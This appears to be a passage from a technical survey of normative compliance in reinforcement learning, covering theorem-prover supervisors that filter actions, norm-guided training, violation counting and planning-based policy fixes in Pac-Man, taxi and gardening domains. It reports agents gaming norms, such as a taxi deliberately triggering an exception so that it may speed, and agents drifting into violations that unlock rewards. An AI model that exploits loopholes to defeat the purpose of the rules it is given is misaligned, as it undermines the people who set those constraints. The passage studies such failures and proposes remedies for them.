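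The reports from the vegan games led to no new norm, since a trap between two ghosts can occur in any corridor. The reports from the vegetarian games were more useful. That trap is harmless there because Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost, so any blue ghost he eats points to a more specific problem. The collision at the power pellet and the dead-end trap could occur at only a few fixed places, so the norm against entering danger could deal with both.

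The new norm had no clear effect on the results. In the preliminary tests, the number of blue ghosts Pac-Man ate fell from one in 100 games to none, and his win rate fell from 94% to 87%, so there seemed to be a trade-off between safety and winning. In the larger tests, he ate no blue ghosts and won about 90% of games with or without the norm. Neufeld and colleagues think extra training explains the difference between the two sets of tests. For example, the dead end contains no food, so a well-trained agent has no reason to go there.

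Neufeld and colleagues would keep the norm anyway as an additional safeguard, and there is a case for doing so, because the collision at the power pellet happened again in later tests on a smaller maze. It accounted for the only ghost eaten in 1,000 games by an agent trained with the supervisor. But the norm helps only at places that someone has already identified, and they accept that designers won't always be able to write a workable rule of this kind.

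The poorly trained agent was more useful for testing the norm base because it reached a situation that the norms did not cover, which the better agent never did in 1,000 games. A designer who tested only the better agent would have concluded that the original norms were sufficient.

### Rewards after a violation

Under the "all-or-nothing" norms, which let Pac-Man eat any ghost after the first, he committed 55 violations in 1,000 games but ate 97 ghosts, 42 of them legally. Under "switch", which then allows only another ghost of the same colour, he committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. In the logs, he never violated the switch norms twice in a game, so in 11 games he used the permission the violation had given him.

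The norms allow Pac-Man to eat the extra legal ghosts. The number of games in which Pac-Man ate a first ghost is more worrying. Until that happens, both norm bases forbid exactly what the plain vegan norm forbids, so a fixed policy should fall into the same traps at the same rate. But Pac-Man ate a ghost in 55 games under one norm base and 57 under the other, compared with at most 43 in the plain vegan test.

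Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase in violations to learning. Under the plain norm, an occasional 200 points from an unavoidable violation had little influence on the agent. Once a violation opened the way to further ghosts, the agent collected more of these rewards, raised the value it assigned to the actions that led to them, and put itself in more situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. At no step did the agent decide to break the norm, and the supervisor still blocked every violation that could be avoided.

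This would be a serious flaw in any system that keeps learning while a supervisor controls it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between 43 and 55 or 57 could be due to chance. The explanation also works only if the agent was still updating its Q-values under supervision, but Neufeld and colleagues describe adding the supervisor to a policy the agent has already learned. Running the same test with learning switched off would show whether their explanation is right.

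### When the policy ignores the filter

The largest failures came from trying to stop Pac-Man from eating ghosts by keeping him away from power pellets, which let him eat ghosts by scaring them. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm against entering danger to the vegan norms and marked the two cells with power pellets as dangerous. Power pellets don't count as food, so Pac-Man can win without them. Under these "cautious" norms he ate no ghosts, but he won only 13.9% of his games.

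The "over-cautious" norms made regions of three by four cells around the power pellets off limits. Pac-Man lost every game because he has to eat all the food to win, and some of it is in those regions. Since the rules made winning impossible, the losses don't measure how well the policy copes with them. They do show that the supervisor will enforce a norm even if it prevents the agent from ever doing its job. Neufeld and colleagues regard that as desirable in some applications but not in all.

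The cautious norms left winning possible, so the 13.9% needs more explanation. Part of the explanation is the layout of the maze. A forbidden cell works like a wall and creates four new dead ends. If an ordinary ghost follows Pac-Man into one, he could save himself by eating the power pellet, but the supervisor forbids it. Standing still breaks no norm, so he still has a compliant action, and the supervisor doesn't search for the lesser evil. He stays where he is and the ghost kills him.

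The rest comes from the way the agent learned its Q-values. In training, it valued each action on the assumption that it could take the best action afterwards. With a supervisor in place, it can take only the best *compliant* action, so the values ought to be based on a different maximum:

$$\text{learned: } r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{needed: } r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_N(s')} Q(s',a')$$

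As before, A_N(s′) contains only the actions that the supervisor leaves on the list.

An invented example shows how this can leave Pac-Man stuck. Suppose he is next to a power pellet, moving onto it has a Q-value of 80, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and he loses one point per step. If he stops, he can still move onto the pellet at the next step, so stopping is worth −1 + 0.9 × 80 = 71. If he steps away, his best next move is to come back, which is also worth 71, so stepping away is worth −1 + 0.9 × 71 = 62.9. The supervisor removes the move onto the pellet, so Pac-Man stops, and he stops again at the next step because the values are the same. If he had learned with the filter in place, each wasted step would have lowered the value of stopping until walking away to look for other food was worth more.

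The real agent computes its Q-values from features, so they would not follow this arithmetic exactly, but Neufeld and colleagues describe the same behaviour. When the filter removes his best move, Pac-Man takes the second best, which is sometimes to stop. He then stays still until the ghosts' movements change the policy's recommendation, though sometimes a ghost catches him first.

The same mismatch exists under the plain vegan norm, where it did little harm. A scared ghost moves on or recovers within 40 frames, and then the blocked action becomes available or stops being attractive. But a power pellet that Pac-Man may not eat stays there for the whole game. How much a filter hurts performance therefore depends on whether the norms block the agent's preferred route briefly or permanently. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* compares the second case to a self-driving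 car whose usual route crosses private land. A supervisor can stop the car at the boundary, but the car then has to turn back and find another way, when it could have taken a permitted road from the start.

Even when the filter enforces only a simple ban on eating ghosts, Pac-Man can win far fewer games. On a five-by-three grid with one ghost, the filter alone stopped him from eating the ghost but cut his win rate from 68.5% to 46.6%. An agent that had also trained on the supervisor's verdicts won 86.3% of its games.

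## Using the supervisor to train the agent

The agent that won 86.3% of its games had trained with the supervisor running. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* calls this method norm-guided reinforcement learning. During training, the supervisor lets the agent break a norm and then penalizes it, rather than removing actions. The agent keeps these penalties separate from the game's points, so it learns two Q-values for each action, one for reward and one for compliance.

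### Learning a second Q-value

The rule that issues the penalties is the non-compliance function:

$$
R_{N,p}(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } Th(s,N) \vdash +\partial_O\,\neg a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here p is a fixed negative number, and Th(s, N) is the same theory that the supervisor builds when it filters actions. If SPINdle proves that action a is forbidden in state s, the agent receives p. The designer no longer has to work out by hand which actions to punish in which states.

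Two definitions, adapted from earlier work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, say what the agent should learn. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a better expected total of penalties from any state. A policy is ethical-optimal if it also earns the highest expected reward that any ethical policy can earn:

$$
V_N^{\pi^*}(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V_N^{\pi}(s) \qquad\qquad V_x^{\pi^*}(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_N} V_x^{\pi}(s)
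$$

V_N is the expected total penalty and V_x is the expected total reward. Π is the set of all policies, and Π_N is the set of ethical ones. An ethical policy can still break norms when it cannot avoid doing so. Neufeld later called these policies "maximally compliant", which describes them better.

Lexicographic selection can produce such a policy. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when their first letters are the same. Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi whose customer is waiting nearby. The speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour, and because there is a parking space close by, the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road.

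| Action | Q-value for reward | Q-value for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi first keeps the actions with the highest Q-value for compliance, which leaves driving at 30 or at 50. It then picks driving at 50 because that has the higher reward. Stopping would earn 40 points more, but it is a violation, and no number of points could make up for that.

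The alternative is to multiply the compliance value by a weight w and add it to the reward value. With a weight of 50, stopping is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and driving at 50 km/h is worth 60, so the taxi still drives. With a weight of 30, stopping is worth 70, so the taxi stops on the road. In this example, any weight above 40 gives the right answer.

Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 multiplies every policy's expected total penalty by ten, so the policy that had the best total still has it. The designer can therefore use −1 with lexicographic selection. With the weighted sum, a penalty ten times as large has the same effect as a weight ten times as large, so the designer still has to find a large enough value for one of them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had proved that such a value exists whenever an ethical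 policy does, and described a way to compute it.

### What training added in Pac-Man

Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games in the small maze with one ghost, then tested each for 1,000 games. The lexicographic agent and the weighted-sum agent learned the same policy, so they share one row in the table.

| Trained on | Filter during tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
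| Points | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Points | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Training on penalties removed most violations but left far more than the filter did. In theory, the agent is guaranteed to reach an ethical policy only once it has learned its Q-values accurately, and 9,000 games were evidently too few for that. When Neufeld added a strong permission to eat the ghost, the supervisor stopped issuing penalties, and the agents' results matched those of the agent trained on points alone.

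In the full-sized maze, where the agents compute Q-values from features, the weighted-sum agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games without a filter. The agent with only a filter ate 43, and an agent with both ate 21. All three won between 90% and 92% of their games. Neufeld concludes that training works better than filtering here, presumably because the trained agent learns to stay out of traps between two ghosts. But the gap between 34 and 43 could easily be chance. The gap between 21 and 43 is less likely to be, so the evidence for combining training and filtering is stronger than the evidence for training alone.

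Lexicographic selection failed completely in this maze. Pac-Man stayed in his starting position, where he could not violate any norms. Once he had learned to expect even a slight penalty for moving, he stayed there regardless of the reward.

The features also caused a problem when Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost. The trained agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. After Neufeld split that feature in two, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. An agent with only the filter ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones without this change, because the supervisor receives its facts separately from the policy's features.

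### Counting violations

The non-compliance function issues the same penalty whether an action breaks one norm or several, so the agent has no reason to choose the lesser evil. Neufeld confirmed this in 2024 with the pacifist merchant, who must stay out of dangerous areas but must hand over its goods if bandits attack it in one. The merchant cannot avoid the first of the two dangerous areas. After norm-guided training, it avoided the second, as it should, but it fought the bandits in the first. Fighting broke two norms and unloading the goods would have broken only one. Since both actions carried a penalty of −1, the merchant chose the one that let it keep its goods.

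Neufeld's remedy, violation counting, gives the agent the same count of unfulfilled obligations that the supervisor can use in a deadlock. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q-value for compliance.
2. Among those, keep the ones that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among those, take the one with the highest Q-value for reward.

With this change, the merchant unloaded its goods. Both numbers come from the same run of SPINdle, so counting adds no work for the prover.

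The order of the first two steps matters. Neufeld built a second map with four dangerous areas, where the merchant can either enter one avoidable area or go around it and then have to pass through two others. The trained merchant entered the avoidable area. If the current count had come first, it would have gone around, complying at that step but committing more violations later.

This kind of foresight depends on the discount factor. Suppose that going around the area leads to violations three and six steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, their penalties add up to 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.26, which is worse than the penalty of 1 for a violation now. With a factor of 0.8, they add up to only about 0.77, so the merchant would go around the area and commit two violations instead of one. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks of limited length.

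Neufeld proved that the three-step policy minimises what the paper calls the expected non-compliance count:

$$
ENCC(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(1 - compl_N(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]
$$

The term compl_N is 1 if the action breaks no norm and 0 if it breaks any. A step with a violation therefore adds nothing to the sum, however many norms the agent breaks on that step. An agent following this policy would break five norms at once rather than one norm on each of two successive steps. The policy uses the number of violations only to break ties between actions with exactly the same Q-value for compliance.

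Running a theorem prover at every step also slows down training. Neufeld's precomputed normative filter, which here stores violation counts, took 484 milliseconds to build for the merchant. It cut the time for 3,000 training games from about 4.5 seconds to 21 milliseconds. The work of building the filter doubles with each label the norm base mentions, so it would take much longer for a norm base with many labels.

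### Neural networks in two mazes

Exact ties are rare when a neural network estimates the Q-values. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023), a master's thesis at TU Wien, adapts norm-guided training to neural networks in three ways.

Schiehl made the penalty equal to the number of violations, so that fighting the bandits would cost 2 and unloading would cost 1. The learned value then covers both present and future violations, and no tie-breaker is necessary. He also let the agent keep every action whose compliance value is within a small margin of the best. Finally, he changed how the agent learns its Q-values for reward, so that each update considers only actions that survive the selection for compliance:

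$$
Q_x(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_x(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_x(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Delta(s')} Q_x(s',a')\,\big]
$$

Δ(s′) is the set of actions that remain after filtering in state s′. Using this set corrects the mismatch that hampered the filtered Pac-Man, whose Q-values were calculated as if he could take any action next.

Schiehl trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games in the small maze and tested each copy for 1,000. The table gives averages, and the times cover both training and testing.

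| Agent | Trained on | Games won | Ghosts eaten | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of Q-values | Points | 81.8% | 586 | 4 minutes |
| Neural network | Points | 94.5% | 993 | 40 minutes |
| Table of Q-values | Points and penalties | 95.5% | 37 | 16 minutes |
| Neural network | Points and penalties | 95.0% | 1.2 | 7.8 hours |

Without any filter, four of the five norm-trained networks ate no ghosts and the fifth ate six. One network won every game, and another won only 87.4%. The agents with a table of Q-values ate far fewer ghosts than Neufeld's did. Longer training accounts for much of the difference, since Schiehl's agent of this type still ate 118 ghosts after 9,000 games.

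The penalties made the agents with a table win more often. Schiehl attributes this to the agents learning to avoid all ghosts, including the ordinary ones that end the game. The norm therefore helped the agent to win, although it lowered its score. A norm that made winning harder would be a tougher test. These agents won only 38% of the games in which they ate a ghost, which Schiehl puts down to situations they had rarely met in training.

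Schiehl's agents did not reach the same level of performance in the full-sized maze after 9,000 training games. The norms can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained on points alone won only about 17% of its games there, while Neufeld's much simpler agents, which used hand-picked features, won about 90%.

### Accepting a small risk of violation

A margin can also make an agent deliberately less strict. Alcaraz's version, δ-lexicographic selection, keeps every action whose compliance value is at most δ below the best, then chooses the one with the highest reward value. Suppose one action has a compliance value of 0 and a reward value of 10, a second has −0.2 and 15, and a third has −1 and 20. Strict selection chooses the first action. With δ set to 0.3, the agent keeps the first two and chooses the second because its reward value is higher.

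Alcaraz offers this for designers who find strict selection too rigid, and as protection against learning errors. If the agent has learned values of 0.999 and 0.998 for two equally compliant actions, strict selection discards one for no good reason.

However, the margin applies to each choice separately, so the designer doesn't directly control the total number of violations. An agent that accepts 0.2 expected violations at each of ten choices may commit two in all, even though each choice was within a margin of 0.3.

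Alcaraz tested both kinds of selection with a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and walls, where a judge based on formal arguments replaces the supervisor. The taxi must collect a passenger and drive to a building. It may not drive on the pavement, exceed the speed limit or stop on the road, although the last two norms have exceptions. After two million training steps in the basic version, it scored 77 of a possible 79 points without violating a norm. It lost the other two points because it could not predict exactly when "morning" would turn into "day", and took a step back instead of picking up the passenger.

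On another map, a single pavement tile offered a shortcut. The strict taxi kept off the pavement. The taxi with a margin of 1 cut across it, committing one violation for a higher score. This shows that the margin works as intended, but a margin of one whole violation is much larger than the margin needed to ignore the difference between 0.999 and 0.998.

### Arranging for a norm not to apply

In one version of the taxi world, the taxi loses no points for waiting until the passenger is on board. After that, it loses a point for each step at normal speed and half a point for each fast step. The norms forbid speeding but make an exception for a taxi that is running late, and in the evening a taxi with a passenger counts as running late. The taxi learned to wait until evening to pick up the passenger and then drive fast. It committed no violation and earned the highest possible score, 140.5 points.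 Judging by the scoring rules, this strategy gained it about 4.5 of those points.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent avoids a norm when it exploits an exception in a way that defeats the norm's purpose, often by causing the exception to apply. Some people did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when they adopted dogs partly to be allowed outside.

The formal definition concerns a step on which an exception has switched a norm off and the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid. Alcaraz recognises two excuses:

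- Something other than the agent switched the norm off, and the agent has no compliant route to its goal.
- The agent switched the norm off while following a fully compliant route to some goal, and it could not have reached that goal compliantly in any other way.

As worded, the definition requires both excuses, but Alcaraz's verdicts on his own examples treat either one as enough.

His remedies give the agent more Q-values to learn. One estimates whether a norm will be switched off. If the agent takes an action when another would have made that less likely, it counts as responsible for the exception. From then on, failing to comply with that norm counts against the agent, even though it is not a violation. The simplest remedy, called Lex, ranks this between violations and reward:

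$$
Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_R
$$

Q_V is the value for violations, Q_C† the value for not complying with norms that the agent itself switched off, and Q_R the value for reward.

For example, a driverless tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It can leave on time, or wait for more passengers and then speed to catch up. Neither plan involves a violation, so Q_V is 0 for both. An agent that compared only violations and reward would wait, because more passengers mean more reward. Under Lex, waiting has a Q_C† of −1, because the tram makes itself late and then exceeds the limit. Leaving on time has a Q_C† of 0, so the tram leaves on time.

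Alcaraz tried three remedies on six small examples, along with a policy that only maximises reward:

| Method | What it adds | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | – | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Counts non-compliance with norms the agent switched off | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | Also prefers the most compliant route to a goal, whoever switched the norm off | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | Also excuses an exception that arose on a compliant route to another goal | 6 of 6 |

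Lex fails, for example, when an obstacle blocks the road and a car may therefore drive on the pavement. Because the car did not cause the exception, Lex lets it use the pavement even when there is a longer legal route, whereas with Lex-C the car takes the legal route.

Only Lex-O gets the remaining example right, though the right answer is debatable. In it, a household's energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best amount from a shared pool. The system takes less to leave some for its neighbours, and the question is whether it may then buy and store grid energy for its own benefit. Alcaraz thinks it may, but notes that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which would then get all six examples right.

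The tests check the definitions more than they provide evidence about trained agents in general. None of the examples involves chance, and Alcaraz designed them to cover the cases that his definition distinguishes. The comparison with a reward-only policy is also too easy, since that policy ignores norms. An agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward, as the taxi did, would have been a better baseline. Lex-C and Lex-O need someone to label the agent's goals. None of the methods covers agents that switch off norms for one another.

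### Filter, train or do both?

Norm avoidance is a side effect of the foresight an agent gains from training. The taxi waited for evening because it had learned how much it could gain from the exception. A policy trained without norms would have no reason to wait, because it would have learned that it could speed at any time. A filter would not have stopped the taxi that waited, because each of its actions complied with the norms.

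An agent that has learned the norms can plan around them. Neufeld extends the example of the car that may not enter a private road by supposing that the street leading to it is one-way. Once the car reaches the private road, the filter can only choose between entering illegally and reversing illegally. A car that had learned the norm would have taken another street. Training also removes the need to run a theorem prover while the agent acts, apart from occasional checks. Neufeld suggests keeping the violation counts and restarting the supervisor to write a report whenever the agent's chosen action breaks a norm.

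The filter is still better when the norms change, because a trained agent has to be retrained. Alcaraz partly solved this by including each norm's status in the state, so that an operator can switch norms on or off. He trained the taxi with random changes to the status of the speeding norm, and it learned to respect the speed limit when an override required it. However, the operator can only switch norms that were part of the training.

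A filter also gives a firmer assurance about each action than training does, because training makes violations rare but doesn't rule out the avoidable ones. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents an algorithm that offers a guarantee for the policy itself by accepting only changes that keep a deontic constraint satisfied, but the algorithm needs to know the probability of every transition.

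Using both methods gave the best results in Pac-Man. Training kept the agent away from situations with no compliant action, and the filter blocked violations that the agent had not learned to avoid. If the norms change, a combined system can enforce a new prohibition at once, although the agent will plan badly until it has trained again. Lifting a prohibition takes longer to have an effect, because an agent that has learned to avoid the action will keep avoiding it even after the filter allows it.

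The two methods can also conflict. On the map with four dangerous areas, the trained merchant entered one it could have avoided, because doing so prevented two later violations. A filter that removed the step into danger whenever a compliant move existed would have made the merchant go the other way and commit more violations in total.

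## Looking several steps ahead

Pac-Man got caught in the maze's traps because the supervisor checks one action at a time. Suppose vegan Pac-Man is in the second cell of a dead end three cells long, with a food pellet in the third. A scared ghost is three cells from the junction at the entrance and can move one cell per step. If he turns round now, he can get through the junction just before the ghost could reach it. If he takes the pellet, the ghost can cut him off and could reach him in the last cell six steps from now. The supervisor lets him take the pellet because no ghost is in range of his next move.

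Training an agent on the norms gives it some foresight, but the designer has to retrain it when the norms change. Adam and Eiter leave the policy unchanged and use a planner to look several moves ahead while the agent is running. In their example, a self-driving car has learned all the traffic rules but still overtakes cyclists alarmingly fast. If someone adds a norm about overtaking, the planner can enforce it until a new policy is ready.

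### Suspending a norm at a price

Planning with conflicting norms is older than the normative supervisor. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, wrote each norm as a formula of linear temporal logic and gave it a weight. Their program turns the formula into an automaton that keeps track of the norm as the agent moves. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton skips the step and the agent pays the norm's weight. The cost of a whole run is

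$$\mathit{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i \text{ suspended at } t} w_i$$

where w_i is the weight of norm i and γ is the discount factor. The program knows the probability of every transition and looks for a policy with the lowest expected cost.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. It had up to four norms:

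| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not let people get injured | 40,000 |

The robot can't always keep the rooms clean, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It sometimes suspends the cleaning norm to recharge, since a flat battery would force it to suspend the norm forever.

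In another scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps. The robot waits, because the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 ≈ 2.97 and the penalty for vacuuming is 200. With broken glass, the robot vacuums immediately and accepts the damage. At each step the person has a one-in-eight chance of changing rooms and being injured, so the expected penalty for leaving the glass for even one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.

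The result is less comfortable in the last scenario, where the person is on the phone in the other room and the robot can interrupt to warn about the glass. The interruption has an expected penalty of about 4, and leaving the glass on the floor forever has a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total, 104, is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up. This choice depends on the discount factor. If it were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200, and by the same arithmetic the robot should vacuum. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether a future violation should count for less than a present one.

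The method requires a lot of computation because, with n norms, every action has 2ⁿ versions, one for each combination of kept and suspended norms. With 20 norms, the agent has more than a million times as many options. The method also requires the exact transition probabilities, which designers rarely have. Adam and Eiter wanted to repair a policy that an agent had already learned, but this method builds a policy from the norms and leaves a separate algorithm to pursue reward among the actions that remain.

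### What a policy fix is

Adam and Eiter call the repaired policy a policy fix. They consider maintenance norms, which the agent must comply with at every step, such as "do not kill." Each violation carries a penalty p, and the fix at time t is

$$\pi' = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\pi'' \in \Pi}{}^{\preceq_Q} \; \max_{\sigma \in Tr(\pi'',\,t)} \; \sum_{t' > t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t')$$

Here Φ is the norm, Π is the set of all policies, and Tr(π″, t) contains every run that policy π″ could produce from time t onwards. The sum is the total penalty for one run. The maximum finds the worst run that the environment could bring about, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst run is the least bad. If policies tie, ⪯_Q selects the one that stays closer to the learned ranking of actions by Q-value. If the worst run has no violations, the fix is strict.

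Because the definition uses the worst case instead of an expected penalty, the designer only has to specify what could happen, not how probable it is. But a plan that leads to a violation once in a thousand games gets the same penalty as one that does so in every second game. The agent then uses the Q-values to choose between the two, as it does between tied actions in a deadlock.

A fix that puts the norm first can also leave the agent stuck, if the only safe plan is to stay away from its goal. Adam and Eiter therefore define a utility-based variant, which subtracts the worst-case penalty from the expected reward r:

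$$\pi' = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi'' \in \Pi} \Big( r(\pi'', s_t, t) - \max_{\sigma \in Tr(\pi'',\,t)} \sum_{t' > t} p(\Phi, s_{t'}, t') \Big)$$

Suppose one plan is worth 20 points and carries no risk, while another is worth 60 points with a worst-case penalty of 30. The ordinary fix selects the safe plan. The utility-based fix selects the riskier one, because 60 − 30 is more than 20. This reintroduces the problem with putting penalties in the reward, since a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for violating the norm. All of Adam and Eiter's experiments use this variant, with penalties set above the reward for any single action.

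### Why the plan has to be short

Finding a fix amounts to conformant planning, the search for a sequence of actions that works whatever the environment does. In general this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory it requires can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If plans are limited to polynomial length, it is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class have the form "is there a plan that gives an acceptable result for every response of the environment?" Even checking a single plan is hard, because the plan fails if any one of a huge number of possible responses leads to an unacceptable result.

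Suppose an agent and one animal can each move in four directions. Over six steps, the agent has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible plans and the animal has as many possible paths, so there are almost 17 million combinations. A second animal raises the total to about 69 billion. A good solver avoids checking them one by one, but in the worst case its running time still grows this way.

Adam and Eiter therefore limit the plan to k steps and call the result a k-policy fix. The agent carries out the first step, or the first few, and then the program computes a new plan. In the dead end, a five-step plan would let Pac-Man take the pellet, because the ghost cannot reach him in that time. A six-step plan would include the possible collision, so he would turn round in time. A longer plan avoids more traps, but whatever its length, a trap can close one step after it ends.

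Using fixed sequences also makes the planner more pessimistic than the definition requires. An agent following a policy can wait to see which way a ghost turns and then go the other way, but a conformant plan has to be safe whichever way the ghost turns. The program may therefore reject a route that the agent could use safely by reacting to the ghost. Replanning after every step lets the agent react to what has happened, but each new plan is still made as if the agent could not react later.

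### Generating a plan in answer set programming

Adam and Eiter compute the plans with answer set programming (ASP), which Hatschka and colleagues had used to weigh norms in a single decision. An ASP program consists of rules of the form

$$a_1 \mid \dots \mid a_l \leftarrow b_1, \dots, b_m,\ \mathit{not}\ c_1, \dots, \mathit{not}\ c_n$$

If all the b's hold and the program gives no grounds for any of the c's, then at least one of the a's holds. A rule with nothing on the left is a constraint. An answer set must satisfy all the rules and be minimal, which roughly means that no smaller part of it would also satisfy them.

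Their running example is a game called Gardener. The agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid and tries to reach a target cell as quickly as possible. Some cells contain walls, and others contain plants or frogs, which die if the agent steps on them. Plants stay still, while each frog moves one cell in an arbitrary direction at every step. An agent trained only to reach the target kills any plant or frog in its way, which the new norm forbids.

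One part of the program generates plans. In simplified form, its main rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{north}(T) \mid \mathit{south}(T) \mid \mathit{west}(T) \mid \mathit{east}(T) \leftarrow T = 1..k\\
&\mathit{agent}(T, C-1, R) \leftarrow \mathit{agent}(T-1, C, R),\ \mathit{west}(T)\\
&:\sim\ \mathit{agent}(T, C, R),\ \mathit{plant}(C, R).\quad [1:2]
\end{aligned}
$$

where T is the time step, C the column and R the row. The first rule makes the solver choose a move for each of the k steps. The second describes the effect of moving west, and there are similar rules for the other directions. The third is a weak constraint, which adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 whenever the agent steps on a plant. A further instruction at level 1 maximises agreement with the learned policy, so the policy's preferences decide only between plans that kill equally few plants.

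When there are no frogs, this part is sufficient, because each plan has only one possible outcome.

### Checking every move a frog could make

Suppose a frog is two cells east of the agent, and the plan is to move east. The frog might hop west into the same cell or go somewhere else. If the program guessed the frog's move in the same way as the agent's and forbade collisions, the plan would pass because the solver could choose a path on which the frog hops away. That would show only that the agent might comply, whereas an acceptable plan has to make a violation impossible.

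A second part of the program checks this using a method called saturation, which exploits the fact that answer sets are minimal. For any given plan, it works like this:

1. The program guesses a path for the frog. It derives *ok* for each step at which the agent and the frog are in different cells and all earlier steps were also *ok*.
2. If the last step is *ok*, the program derives *sat*, and *sat* in turn makes it add every possible frog move to the set. All the harmless paths therefore end up as the same large set.
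3. A harmful path never leads to *sat*, so its set stays small. It is part of the large set, which means that the large set is no longer minimal and cannot be an answer set.
4. A constraint rejects any set without *sat*, which removes the small set too.

If any of the frog's paths is harmful, the plan has no answer set and the solver has to try another plan. If all paths are harmless, the large set remains an answer set. Impossible paths, such as one through a wall, also lead to *sat*, so they cannot rule out a plan.

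This check alone would leave the agent with no plan when every plan carries some risk. Adam and Eiter therefore let the solver mark a step as *bad*, which makes it count as *ok* but adds a penalty at level 3. The rule they print for this does not require the earlier steps to be *ok*, so marking only the last step would excuse a dead frog anywhere in the plan, and the penalty could never exceed 1. Adding the missing condition would fix this.

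### Making the program fast enough

Before an ASP solver starts searching, it has to replace the variables in each rule with every value they could take, a step called grounding. On a 100-by-100 grid, the agent and a frog each have 10,000 possible positions, so a rule comparing their positions has 100 million versions for every time step. If the program stores columns and rows separately, comparing the columns takes only 100 × 100 = 10,000 versions, and comparing the rows takes another 10,000.

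Adam and Eiter also restrict the program to a window with radius r around the agent. Nothing outside the window can affect the first r/2 steps, because an agent and a frog moving toward each other get only two cells closer per step. The solver grounds the rules for the window once at the start, then only updates which facts are true. A small window makes long plans less useful. In the dead end, for example, the ghost is five cells from Pac-Man, so a six-step plan with a window of radius 3 would not include the ghost.

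### Gardens, mazes and a network router

Adam and Eiter generated 80 gardens with frogs and 80 without, on square grids with sides of 10, 25, 50 or 100 cells. Walls filled a quarter of each grid, and plants and frogs filled 5% or 10%. The table shows averages for the largest grids, which had 1,000 plants in the gardens without frogs, and 250 plants and 250 frogs in the others. The program computed a new plan at every step.

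| Window and horizon | Plants killed, no frogs | Time per step | Plants / frogs killed, with frogs | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 11.2 | – | 4.00 / 2.80 | – |
| r = 3, k = 1 | 6.0 | 0.18 s | 2.02 / 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| r = 3, k = 4 | 3.5 | 0.20 s | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.47 s |
| r = 3, k = 6 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 0.86 / 0.64 | 1.44 s |
| r = 5, k = 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.02 / 0.66 | 6.53 s |

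Looking one step ahead removed about half of the killings, and looking four steps ahead removed a large share of the rest. Looking further ahead helped only a little more and took much more time. With frogs, the widest window and longest horizon did no better than the narrower window, but each step took more than four times as long and the program needed 55 seconds to start. Carrying out two steps of each plan before computing the next one halved the average time and had little effect on the number of killings.

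Even without frogs, when the program could predict every outcome exactly, the agent still killed almost three plants on its way. The utility-based fix may explain why. To stop the agent from going round in circles, Adam and Eiter penalised returning to the same cell and, when the agent did return, increased the reward for following the policy. An agent that cannot find a way round the plants within its window will therefore tend to trample one eventually.

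Adam and Eiter remark that the normative supervisor amounts to their method with a horizon of one step and a window wider than 2. This gives a direct measure of what planning adds. They tested the vegan norm on a ghost-hunting policy over 1,000 games per setting, in the maze used for the supervisor and in a 28-by-27 maze with four ghosts:

| Maze | Setting | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
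|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ghosts | Learned policy alone | 1.65 | 92% | 1,559 |
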